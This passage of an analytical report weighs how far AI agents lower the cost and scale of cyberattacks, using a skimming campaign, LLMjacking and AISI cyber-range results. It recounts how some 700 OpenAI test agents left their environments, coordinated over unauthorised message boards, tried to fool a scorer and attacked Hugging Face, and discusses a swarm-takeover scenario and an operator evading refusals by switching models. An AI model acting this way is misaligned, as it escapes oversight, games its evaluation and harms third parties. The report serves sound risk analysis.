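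The success rate is harder to estimate. Dividing 27 companies by 105 projects gives 26%, but the operator had deleted 57 of the projects, so Gambit could not analyse them. The targets weren't a random sample either. ITmedia reports that the operator had filtered lists of candidates and, in some cases, already held an administrator's password before giving the target to an agent. Gambit also describes the companies as compromised "to varying degrees". Dividing 27 by the ceiling of 470 to 710 would be worse, because the count of victims covers five days while the ceiling is based on about seven weeks of spending.

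Gambit's figures on speed are more useful. Between 23 and 31 August, the scanning framework ran 146 times against 138 hosts, completing 633 hours of scanning in 195 hours. An average scan took more than four hours, about three ran at once, and the operator scanned about 17 hosts a day. At the same price and scan speed, examining 10,000 targets in a single day would cost about $255,000 and require about 1,800 simultaneous scans. A large gang could afford that, and a state certainly could, so the price of looking for weaknesses is little reason to doubt the strong claim.

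The campaign was small for online skimming. Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report 2025* counted more than 10,500 active infections with skimming code that year, affecting over 23 million online transactions. The campaign's 119 sites are equal to about 1% of that number. Criminals were already skimming on an industrial scale before this operator arrived, but the Gambit case stands out for how little human work it took.

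The operator typed 1,951 prompts in all, an average of at most 72 for each of the 27 companies, or about 16 for each of the 119 sites. In an earlier case that Gambit investigated, the attacker used 1,088 prompts against nine government agencies, or about 120 for each, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. Check Point describes that attacker as a single operator who worked for about two months. In a third Gambit case, a ransomware group used an AI coding agent against ten organisations in about six weeks, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. Twenty-seven companies in five days is a much faster pace, although online shops are probably easier targets than government agencies. Three cases are also too few to establish a trend.

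### Computing power, accounts and stolen access

Attackers can use money to make more attempts only if someone will supply them with AI. In September 2026, Google's threat intelligence group described the cost of premium models and powerful computers as "one of the primary barriers" for attackers, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* supports this, reporting that the average price of an AI account on criminal forums more than doubled in 2026, while the numbers of buyers and sellers both rose sharply. Demand seems to have grown faster than supply.

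The cost of computing is a much lower barrier for attackers who can manage with cheaper models. Gambit's operator used models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai to scan and break in, and an Anthropic model to direct the campaign. If cheap models keep improving, cost will limit fewer attackers.

AI providers can also refuse requests or close accounts. Google disabled the assets of a Chinese-linked espionage group that had tried to use Gemini to design an attack framework. Newer Anthropic models refused the requests of Gambit's operator, who then used an older one. Refusals slow attackers and worsen their results, although attackers can switch to another developer's model, as ARTEX users can. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers has no account to lose. But 1,800 simultaneous scans would take a lot of computers, so open-weight models loosen the limit on accounts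 most for small and medium-sized campaigns.

Attackers can also steal access to AI, which security companies call LLMjacking. They break into a company's cloud account, or find a key a programmer accidentally published, and run models at the company's expense. In the worst cases that Google's incident responders handled in 2026, the victims' bills reached $1 million.

The thieves often resell the access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a resale service, Jet Night, that offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, when a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. At $25.46 each, that sum would pay for about 39,000 scans. Other resellers charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, the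 word fragments by which developers bill, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). Some attackers look for free access. In March 2026, researchers at Zenity Labs recorded someone targeting a third party's live website by sending an attack agent's instructions to an AI server that its owner had left open to the internet.

Stolen access is cheap but unreliable. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims noticed the theft and revoked their keys. In another case, a network of hijacked computers made millions of AI calls in about a day before it was cut off. These interruptions are a serious nuisance for a criminal who wants a steady income over months, but they would matter less to an attacker who wanted one large burst of attacks, since a few hours might be enough. Stolen access therefore loosens the limit most in the scenario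 the strong claim describes. Companies that cap their AI spending and watch for sudden jumps in use help protect other people as well as themselves.

### Running out of easy targets

A bigger budget doesn't help once the attacker has tried every organisation that has the flaw. If 5,000 companies run a program and 1,000 of them haven't patched it, an agent that exploits the flaw perfectly gets 1,000 victims, however many attempts it makes. Attackers already compete for the same machines. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a criminal's server that held tools for removing the hidden access that rival attackers had left.

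The same server ran a framework that watched popular web applications for new patches, worked out which flaw each patch repaired, then wrote an exploit and launched it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole sequence without a person involved. In September it had still reported no fully autonomous attacks. According to Google, models do well with flaws that already have a patch because the attacker can work from a small set of sources, such as the old and new code and the release notes, while finding a zero-day takes a much broader search (NTN24, *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*).

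A framework like this gives attackers more targets by reaching n-days early, while most customers are still exposed. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. The supply of flaws is growing too. Google found that disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-day exploits averaged 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, then jumped to 22 in August. One month doesn't establish a trend, and these counts leave out failed exploits. After the makers of PHP, a widely used web programming language, patched two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, most of them probably written by AI.

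Gambit's operator also went after the kind of custom-built systems that Zhuo and colleagues expected agents to make profitable. According to ITmedia, the operator removed shops on the major e-commerce platforms from at least one list and picked out some that ran their own code. The victims also included a Fortune 500 company and an airline, but a company can't count on being safe just because it is small or its software is unusual. The supply of targets may be the limit on attackers that is loosening the most.

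### Noise

Google's analysts wrote that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. The risk of detection also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of alerting someone who gets the attacker's servers blocked, the chance of at least one such alert is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. A very large campaign will therefore probably be noticed, and its size will depend on how much the attacker achieves before then and how quickly they can set up again elsewhere.

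For now, noise limits attackers mainly at organisations that monitor their networks. The operator in Gambit's report was active for more than two months, and the campaign was still running when Gambit published the report. Attackers can also make their traffic look normal. In spring 2026, one attacker ran agents from a victim's own cloud account, so the traffic reached other organisations from a legitimate address. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier.

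### Turning access into money or damage

The operator Gambit discovered got into at least 27 companies in five days, but the 600,000 card records came from only two. Skimming code collects card numbers without further instructions, which removes some of the human work, but somebody still has to sell the cards or buy goods with them before the banks cancel them. After Gambit's discovery, another company, Overwatch Data, took on alerting the card issuers, according to Clubic's *Des agents IA volent 600 000 cartes de crédit* (2026). Fresh records are probably in demand, since Mastercard (2026) reported that the number of stolen card records for sale fell by almost 20% in 2025. But the number of cards taken isn't enough to calculate the operator's profit.

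Agents don't yet seem to be good at spending stolen money. The security vendor HUMAN Security followed one that was apparently trying to use stolen cards on a shopping site. Over two days it added cards eleven times and tried six times to complete a payment, and its only success came from redeeming loyalty points. One case is weak evidence, and banks will stop some fraud however capable the agent is. Still, the difficulty of spending stolen money shows fewer signs of easing than the other limits on criminals.

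It gives much less protection against an attacker who wants to cause damage. An agent in the Gambit campaign was supposed to delete its own working files at a bicycle retailer, but its instructions were too broad and it wiped 180 database tables, including the company's backups. The operator had nothing to gain from this. Destroying data requires no negotiation, buyer or money laundering, so attackers who set out to do it could harm a much larger share of the companies they broke into. Stopping a power station or a water plant, however, requires an understanding of the equipment.

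### Why faster agents do not shorten an attack in proportion

An attack's duration has two parts:

total time = working time ÷ speed-up + waiting time

Suppose an intrusion takes 10 hours of work and 30 hours of waiting for an administrator to log in, a nightly backup to run, or the attacker to wake up and read a report. An agent that works ten times faster cuts the total from 40 hours to 31, and working faster still could not bring it below 30.

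The shortest times therefore come from operations that involve hardly any waiting. In the attack from a victim's cloud account, agents collected thousands of other organisations' passwords and keys, and the attacker planned, built and ran the operation in under six hours. Sela's times for Gambit's operator, usually under a day and often a few hours, cover only the break-in, as does the FBI's three-hour figure. After that, the attacker earns money from skimming code only as fast as customers shop, so collecting 10,000 cards on a site with 200 orders a day takes at least 50 days.

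Waiting lengthens each attack, but it limits the number of victims only when many intrusions are waiting for the same operator. A hundred intrusions can wait at the same time for different administrators to log in, and starting more doesn't delay the others. If they all need the same operator, they queue. An operator who works eight hours a day can handle 48 targets a day at ten minutes each, or 240 at two minutes each, and faster agents only lengthen the queue. For a criminal campaign, the number of human decisions per target is therefore a better guide to its possible size than the speed of its agents.

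Delays matter least to a state that is building up access for a crisis, because it can break into targets slowly over a year and then attack them all at once.

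## Judging whether large numbers of agents can coordinate an attack

Agents can break into a thousand organisations over a year by each working alone on one target, and that is enough to make the weak claim true. To disable all thousand on the same morning, they must coordinate, that is, share what they find, divide the labour or time their actions to fit together. The strong claim therefore depends partly on how well large numbers of agents can coordinate.

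### What coordination adds and what it costs

Sharing findings can add the most to an attack. Suppose 1,000 agents each attack a different company, all the companies use the same program, and each agent has a 1% chance of working out how to exploit it. If the agents work separately, about ten would break in. If they share, the first to succeed can tell the others, and the attack may reach all 1,000 companies. Sharing adds little if every company has different flaws.

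Dividing the work among agents helps mostly against a single difficult target, because the agents can specialise and search in several places at once. The gain is limited because some steps depend on earlier ones. For example, ten agents can search ten servers at the same time, but none can use an administrator's password until one of them finds it.

Agents need very few messages to attack at the same time, since the attacker only has to give them all the same date. The hard part is keeping access until then. If defenders have a 1% chance per day of finding each intrusion, an attacker who holds 200 networks will lose about two on the first day and have about 110 left after 60 days. The losses will be larger if finding one intrusion helps defenders find others. Agents that share tools and methods leave similar traces, as unrelated attackers would not, so one alert defender could expose dozens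 of intrusions at once.

Errors also do more damage when agents depend on one another. If 100 agents attack separately and each has a 99% chance of success, about 99 succeed. If the whole attack fails whenever any one of them fails, it has only a 37% chance of success. An attack on 100 hospitals can tolerate mistakes because it doesn't need every agent to succeed, but an attack on one well-defended network often can't, because one agent's mistake may alert the staff.

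Communication also gets harder as the number of agents grows. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but 1,200 agents form more than 700,000, so they can't all message one another directly. They need a shared noticeboard, a few coordinators, or both, and a mistake on the noticeboard or by a coordinator can spread to every agent.

### Tests of many agents against one

The best-known measurement comes from Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), which describes MDASH, a system that runs more than 100 specialised agents on several AI models. Some agents look for flaws in a program's code, others argue about whether each suspected flaw is real, and others try to trigger it. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, MDASH reproduced 88.45%. The next entry on the public leaderboard, which GeekWire's *Microsoft’s multi-agent AI system tops Anthropic’s Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*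 identifies as Anthropic's model Mythos, scored 83.1%, so MDASH missed about a third fewer flaws.

MDASH's CyberGym result is weak evidence about coordinated attacks. CyberGym supplies the source code and a description of the flaw, so there is no network to explore and no defender. Microsoft's agents also look for flaws independently before the system combines their results into one report, so a good part of what MDASH does is parallel work followed by a review. Microsoft used generally available models and concluded that the software around them contributes a lot. That is plausible, but the two entries differed in both models and software, and the five-point gap could have come from better tools or more computing as easily as from teamwork.

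The gain was also smaller than independent attempts would produce. If a second attempt had the same 83% chance of success as the first and failed for unrelated reasons, two attempts would solve 97% of the tasks. MDASH's agents have different roles, so they don't amount to 100 attempts, but the system still fell well short of 97%. Its agents probably failed on the remaining tasks for shared reasons. Microsoft's own analysis supports this, since 82% of the failures in which MDASH looked in the wrong part of the code came from tasks with vague descriptions.

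Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes a swarm, a large group of agents working on one goal, that searched for software flaws. The agents built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular types of flaw. Anthropic predicts that this kind of specialisation and coordination will come to beat uncoordinated search. But it adds that an agent that missed a flaw in this experiment did not undermine the others' work, and that coordination is much harder when agents depend on one another, as they do in large software projects. Scanning many companies is like the search for flaws, but working through one company's network is more like a large software project, because each agent relies on access that others have gained and could lose.

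### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented attack coordinated by agents hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying it and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text.

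OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden text, the flag, as proof. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because of an oversight by the test's developers. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone, but some left their test environment, and many found a place where they could leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

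Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate their flags without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject flags obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked, and METR thinks stealing the answers was a less important motive. They were not after money and did not set out to do damage. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI was not using a scorer of this kind, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

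The attack grew quickly. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and early the next morning it found a way to read data from the company's servers. About 20% of the agents that METR counted as active were taking part at that point, and more than 90% were by the afternoon. That afternoon another agent ran its own code on the servers and became one of several coordinators that assigned the others to different parts of the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at once. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but does not know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

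*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own investigation also found agents collaborating and delegating tasks, and that the agents sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or "collective".

### How much the coordination helped

Individual agents made the crucial discoveries and shared them, so that hundreds of others could use them within hours. This fits the example of the 1,000 companies, except that here all the agents had the same target. The agents also divided the labour to some extent. Before the attack, one agent had begun to organise projects for fooling the scorer, and it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it.

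A single agent could not have run some of the group's experiments. Several agents risked failing their own tasks, or did fail them, to learn something useful for the others. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

The board also had large drawbacks. If each of the 1,200 agents had read all of the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files, they would have read about 76 million messages in total. The agents soon had trouble with the length of the list, and some set up mailboxes to read only what concerned them. The earliest case METR found of one agent clearly copying this idea from another came about thirteen hours after the first mailbox. The investigators could decode only 4,489 of the 5,855 files in the copy of the board they received, and most of the others were corrupt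 or incomplete.

The agents also invented rules for holding or vetoing risky actions, but these worked inconsistently. One agent announced a high-stakes step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Another had asked the others to wait but found that somebody had overwritten its files. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

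The most damaging error was believing that the scorer would read the records. This belief spread on the board, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past an obstacle that apparently did not exist. A thousand agents working separately might have made the same mistake, since nearly all were copies of one model and could read the same paper about ExploitGym. But some would probably have submitted their flags anyway and passed. The group had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, though the sudden end of so many runs may have prevented it. METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

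So the case shows that hundreds of agents can share discoveries and join an attack within hours, even if nobody has designed a system for this. It provides much less evidence about an attack on many organisations, because the agents had one victim and never had to hold access to many networks and strike at an agreed time. About 95% of them also ran on a single experimental OpenAI model. METR noticed that they often understood each other's very terse messages, perhaps because they were copies of the same AI with similar tasks. A criminal's mixture of cheaper models might not work together as smoothly.

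OpenAI also supplied the computing, in some cases for days, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. METR thinks those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. OpenAI had METR leave out the size of the agents' budgets, which makes it hard for outsiders to estimate what the same attack would cost a criminal. The records were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. The investigators warn that this analysis may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attacking agents were.

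### Attacks that nobody ordered

Nobody at OpenAI asked for the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group. Franzen describes other cases. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki, trading answers and ways around their restrictions. Researchers have since found at least ten other websites that OpenAI's agents used for unauthorised messages. They also linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages on RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers, in May.

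Other developers have this problem too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 incidents in which major developers' agents falsified results, escaped from tests or went against their users' wishes. Anthropic's Claude models reached the real internet during misconfigured security tests. Anthropic says each of these cases involved a single agent and no coordination, according to AgenPress' *L'Intelligenza Artificiale potrebbe controllare Internet in 6-12 mesi* (2026).

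Multiplying the number of agent runs by a small chance of an unauthorised attack gives the average number of attacks, but the Hugging Face case shows that they can be concentrated in one incident. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the message board, and most of those that did attacked the same company. One agent's discovery had made an attack easier and more attractive for all the others. A developer could therefore have months with no incident and then one that involves hundreds of agents, so a long period without incidents is less reassuring than it seems. Keeping agents from communicating, and checking that they can't, may do more to limit the worst case than making each agent slightly less likely to misbehave.

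### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei based his warning on the Hugging Face attack. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, he called for slower AI development and for outside evaluators with permanent access to AI companies. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes the essay at length. He worried that 6 to 12 months later, a swarm of this kind with "greater capabilities but a similar level of misalignment" might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers that someone controls remotely. Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue goals its developers did not intend. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

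Some press reports omitted these conditions. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) says in its summary line that swarms could take over the internet in as little as six months, without mentioning a botnet. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* joins two of Amodei's sentences and drops the condition about greater capabilities. AgenPress is closer to the original, treating the window from March to September 2027 as a risk scenario, not a firm prediction.

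Amodei's reasoning can be set out in four steps:

- A swarm of agents has already carried out an attack that nobody ordered.
- AI is improving so fast that a much more capable swarm could exist within 6 to 12 months.
- By then, developers may not have made their agents much better behaved or better contained.
- A swarm like that could take over a vast number of computers and keep control of them.

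METR's findings support the claim that a swarm has already attacked. The agents made sacrifices for one another, but Amodei's phrase "fanatically devoted collective" overstates their devotion. They also got in each other's way, and the agent that first proposed one of the risky experiments later abandoned its own attempt because it judged that the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit to the others.

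There is good evidence that models are quickly getting better at hacking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face attack. The average success rate on simulated multi-stage attacks was 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra, though in a separate set of tests neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category. A gain of this size would make each agent in a swarm considerably more dangerous, but it wouldn't necessarily make a thousand agents coordinate better. Some of the failures on the message board came from bad judgement rather than a lack of hacking skill.

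Developers partly control whether their agents are contained. OpenAI can remove impossible tasks, separate its agents properly and keep its filters on. But its record in July somewhat supports Amodei's pessimism. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 4 July their activity caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems, and the company investigated, paused some tests and wiped the board the agents were using. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the following evening agents were exchanging messages again.

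The step from there to the entire internet is the weakest. The Hugging Face agents got deep into one company. The Morris worm reached about a tenth of a tiny and fairly uniform Internet, and CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed less than 1% of Windows machines. A swarm that shared discoveries could do better than either by finding new flaws as it went, but it would still need a great many flaws to get into such varied systems. But it could do enormous harm without reaching the whole internet. Damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars would be at least twenty times the cost of NotPetya, and a botnet covering a small fraction of the world's computers might cause that much if its victims included the right organisations.

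Amodei also specifies that the botnet would be persistent, but the July attack counts against this. The agents' models ran on OpenAI's computers, so the attack shrank as soon as the runs stopped. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, one reported that its credentials no longer worked, and another mistook the lockout for an overloaded server and waited. Ordinary malicious software can keep computers hijacked without any AI. But to keep them while their owners cleaned up, a swarm would have to go on finding new ways in. Like an adaptive worm, it would need a model that nobody can switch off.

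### The sceptics' replies

In *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, Rao contrasts the story of an emerging machine civilisation with the view of sceptics in the security field, who see an ordinary security failure involving badly isolated software, exposed credentials, excessive privileges and an irresponsible test. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport similarly describes agents as fairly simple programs and considers the real explanation of the "swarms" in the July attack relatively mundane.

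The sceptics are largely right that the causes are ordinary security failures, so ordinary measures can fix them. But such failures can still lead to very large attacks. Most of the large attacks on record began with mundane weaknesses, such as the missing patches that let WannaCry spread, and the Morris worm showed that a simple mechanism can do a lot of harm if enough copies of it run. Hundreds of agents exploited the weaknesses at Hugging Face within a day, and a single intruder would have been less of a threat to a company with the same weaknesses.

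Other critics doubt the people giving the warnings. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) mentions that some had dismissed earlier warnings as hype meant to generate excitement about AI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports a more specific criticism, that Anthropic had treated Mythos Preview as exceptionally dangerous, yet GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without catastrophe. That is a fair reason to distrust forecasts of disaster from people who want to emphasize a capability's importance. It is less relevant to Amodei's scenario, which could begin in a developer's own tests of an unreleased model with safeguards off. Some of the people who are worried also don't run AI companies. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned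 Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot.

Neither side has much evidence about whether a swarm could hold thousands of varied networks at once. Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months is best treated as an informed worry about how fast the gap might close, since the date can't be derived from the published evidence. His scenario would become much more credible if agents regained access after defenders had removed them, but not if there were only more cases like the one in July, in which agents attack a single company and stop when their runs end.

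An attack by a swarm under human direction would depend on fewer conditions, because a state could choose the targets and the date itself and wouldn't need any model to be misaligned. The agents would have to work in parallel and share what they found, which the July agents did without instructions. They would also have to avoid attracting attention for months, whereas the July agents were conspicuous.

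## Reading tests of what AI models can do in cyber offence

An attack by a swarm of AI agents depends on what each agent can do in a network it has never seen, whether a person or a misaligned model directs the swarm. Published tests are the best evidence of this, but they are easy to misread. The same model can have accurate scores of 73% on one test and 16% on another in the same spring.

### Puzzles, real software and simulated networks

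The simplest test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must exploit a weakness in one small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 96 narrow tasks of roughly this kind, at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical background and little security training, and the hardest usually require an expert with ten years' experience. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

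A good puzzle score shows that a model has a skill, but not that it would know when to use it, because anyone who gets a puzzle knows there is something to find. Puzzles can also become too easy to rank leading models. The Decoder reported that every leading model had been fully solving AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026.

Other tests use real software. In the easier ones, the testers tell the model where the flaw is and ask for a working exploit. ExploitBench does this with 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In the harder ones, the model gets only a goal. FrontierCyber, a test of this kind by the security company Irregular, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws and no prepared route. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for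 GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, so either the labels don't match what AI models find difficult, or there are too few challenges per level to tell. The gain between models is therefore more informative than the score at any level. The score also doesn't measure how often a model finds zero-days, because some challenges can be solved with an already known flaw.

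A cyber range is the test that comes closest to a whole attack. The agent has to move from machine to machine in a simulated network, find out for itself what is there, and use what it learns in later steps. Ranges take experts a long time to build, so few exist.

Which of these tests matter depends on the threat model. If an attacker is short of exploits, as the makers of WannaCry would have been without a leak, the relevant evidence is tests on real software. The gang attacking the imaginary dairy was short of skilled people to explore the network, so range results matter a great deal in its case and a model's ability to break Chrome hardly matters.

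### The 32-step range

The Last Ones, AISI's best-known range, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login. It has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move between machines to reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

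In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It completed 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts therefore ended at around step 18 on average. They count as failures on the range, but a real company might already have lost passwords and files by that point.

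In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts. The better figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 3 of 10, from AISI's own later post, rather than the 2 of 10 in The Decoder's article on the first results.

With only ten attempts, a difference of one success means little. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, since two equally good versions with nine successes between them would split them 6 to 3 or more unevenly about 37% of the time. The improvement is more credible because the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts on a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

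The Last Ones has become less useful for comparing the leading models. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had solved it, and the best two completed it in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts. According to Epoch AI, Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, improved only modestly on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks.

The range also leaves out most of what protects a real company. It has no security software and no staff looking for intruders, so an agent isn't penalised for actions that would normally trigger alerts. The builders put in a route to the database, so the agent can be sure that one exists. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access, a description that fits the dairy's network rather well.

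Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, which may be unfamiliar to a model trained mostly on ordinary computing. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the simulated network, so its failure is not evidence about its skill with the machinery. The newer version succeeded three times, which shows that a model can get through one simulated plant. Real plants differ in equipment, age and layout, so success in one simulation is only weak evidence about attacks on real ones.

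Ten attempts on one network measure how reliably a model beats that network, but not what share of networks it could beat, which an estimate of a very large attack would need. A model that finishes The Last Ones every time might fail every time on a different company's network.

### Time horizons for cyber tasks

AISI also tracks progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI estimates the expert time for each of its narrow tasks, then uses a model's results to work out the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so it should solve four in five tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble AISI's. The 16 minutes is the expert's working time, not the model's.

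In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, AISI had revised its estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

Leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks, a related but broader skill, imply 4.2 months. But AISI's tasks are becoming too short to measure the most capable models. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the others.

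The horizon also depends heavily on how much computing the model can use. AISI's trend uses a small budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, kept fixed to compare models over time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the leading models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with that budget and 14 hours with 50 million tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

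These figures allow a rough projection to spring 2027. If the leading models of spring 2026 had a 14-hour horizon and it doubles every 4.7 months, it will reach about 80 hours, or two working weeks for a human expert. If it doubles every 8 months, it will reach about 40 hours, or one working week. Both estimates assume that growth stays exponential and that longer tasks are difficult in the same ways as shorter ones. They may be too low, because the doubling times were measured with small budgets and AISI has found faster growth with large ones. The starting point is also uncertain, because 14 hours is longer than any task AISI used.

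Even if the projection is right, a two-week horizon applies to self-contained tasks. A defended network can change while the agent works on it, for instance when an administrator notices something odd and resets the passwords.

### A network with defences

The strongest test so far of an attack on a defended network is AISI's Zero Energy range, whose results came out on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. Its corporate, management and research systems are separate, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and endpoint protection monitors the machines for malicious activity. Nobody planted a route for the attacker. The models had a network connection but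 no login, and their only goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra achieved this in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI reported that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, and that it had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges.

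Two of the objections to The Last Ones don't apply to Zero Energy, because the attack path was not planted and the network had some automated protection. The objection about people still applies, because nobody was watching the alerts. In 15 hours, a good security team would have had many chances to notice something and cut the attacker off. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh, who said that the results are not proof that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He added that they are also not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

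Some of the other limits made the models' task easier. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones, so the result is weaker evidence than AISI intended of their ability to get in from outside. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the most recent patches.

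Other differences from real life may have made the test harder. The network was small and tidy, with no real users or leftover equipment, whereas real intruders often get in through something like the dairy's forgotten portal. Haigh noted that the test network may be more secure than many live company networks. The agents also worked without human help, and AISI thinks that a person steering them, a bigger budget or a better agent framework could improve the results. The network also lacked the cloud services that most organisations rely on. Attacking a cloud account takes different skills, so it is harder to say how this affected the result.

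On balance, Zero Energy is good evidence that careful configuration and automated protection will not by themselves keep out the best models. This makes it more important to have people who notice intrusions and respond to them, a defence that no government range has yet tested.

### AgentCyberRange

AISI doesn't publish its ranges, so outsiders can't repeat its tests. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), released in June by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, is an open alternative. It tests breaking in separately from what an attacker does afterwards. The break-in tests use 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, and 18 of those flaws were zero-days when the team collected them. For the later stage, the team built eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total, of which 113 are decoys.

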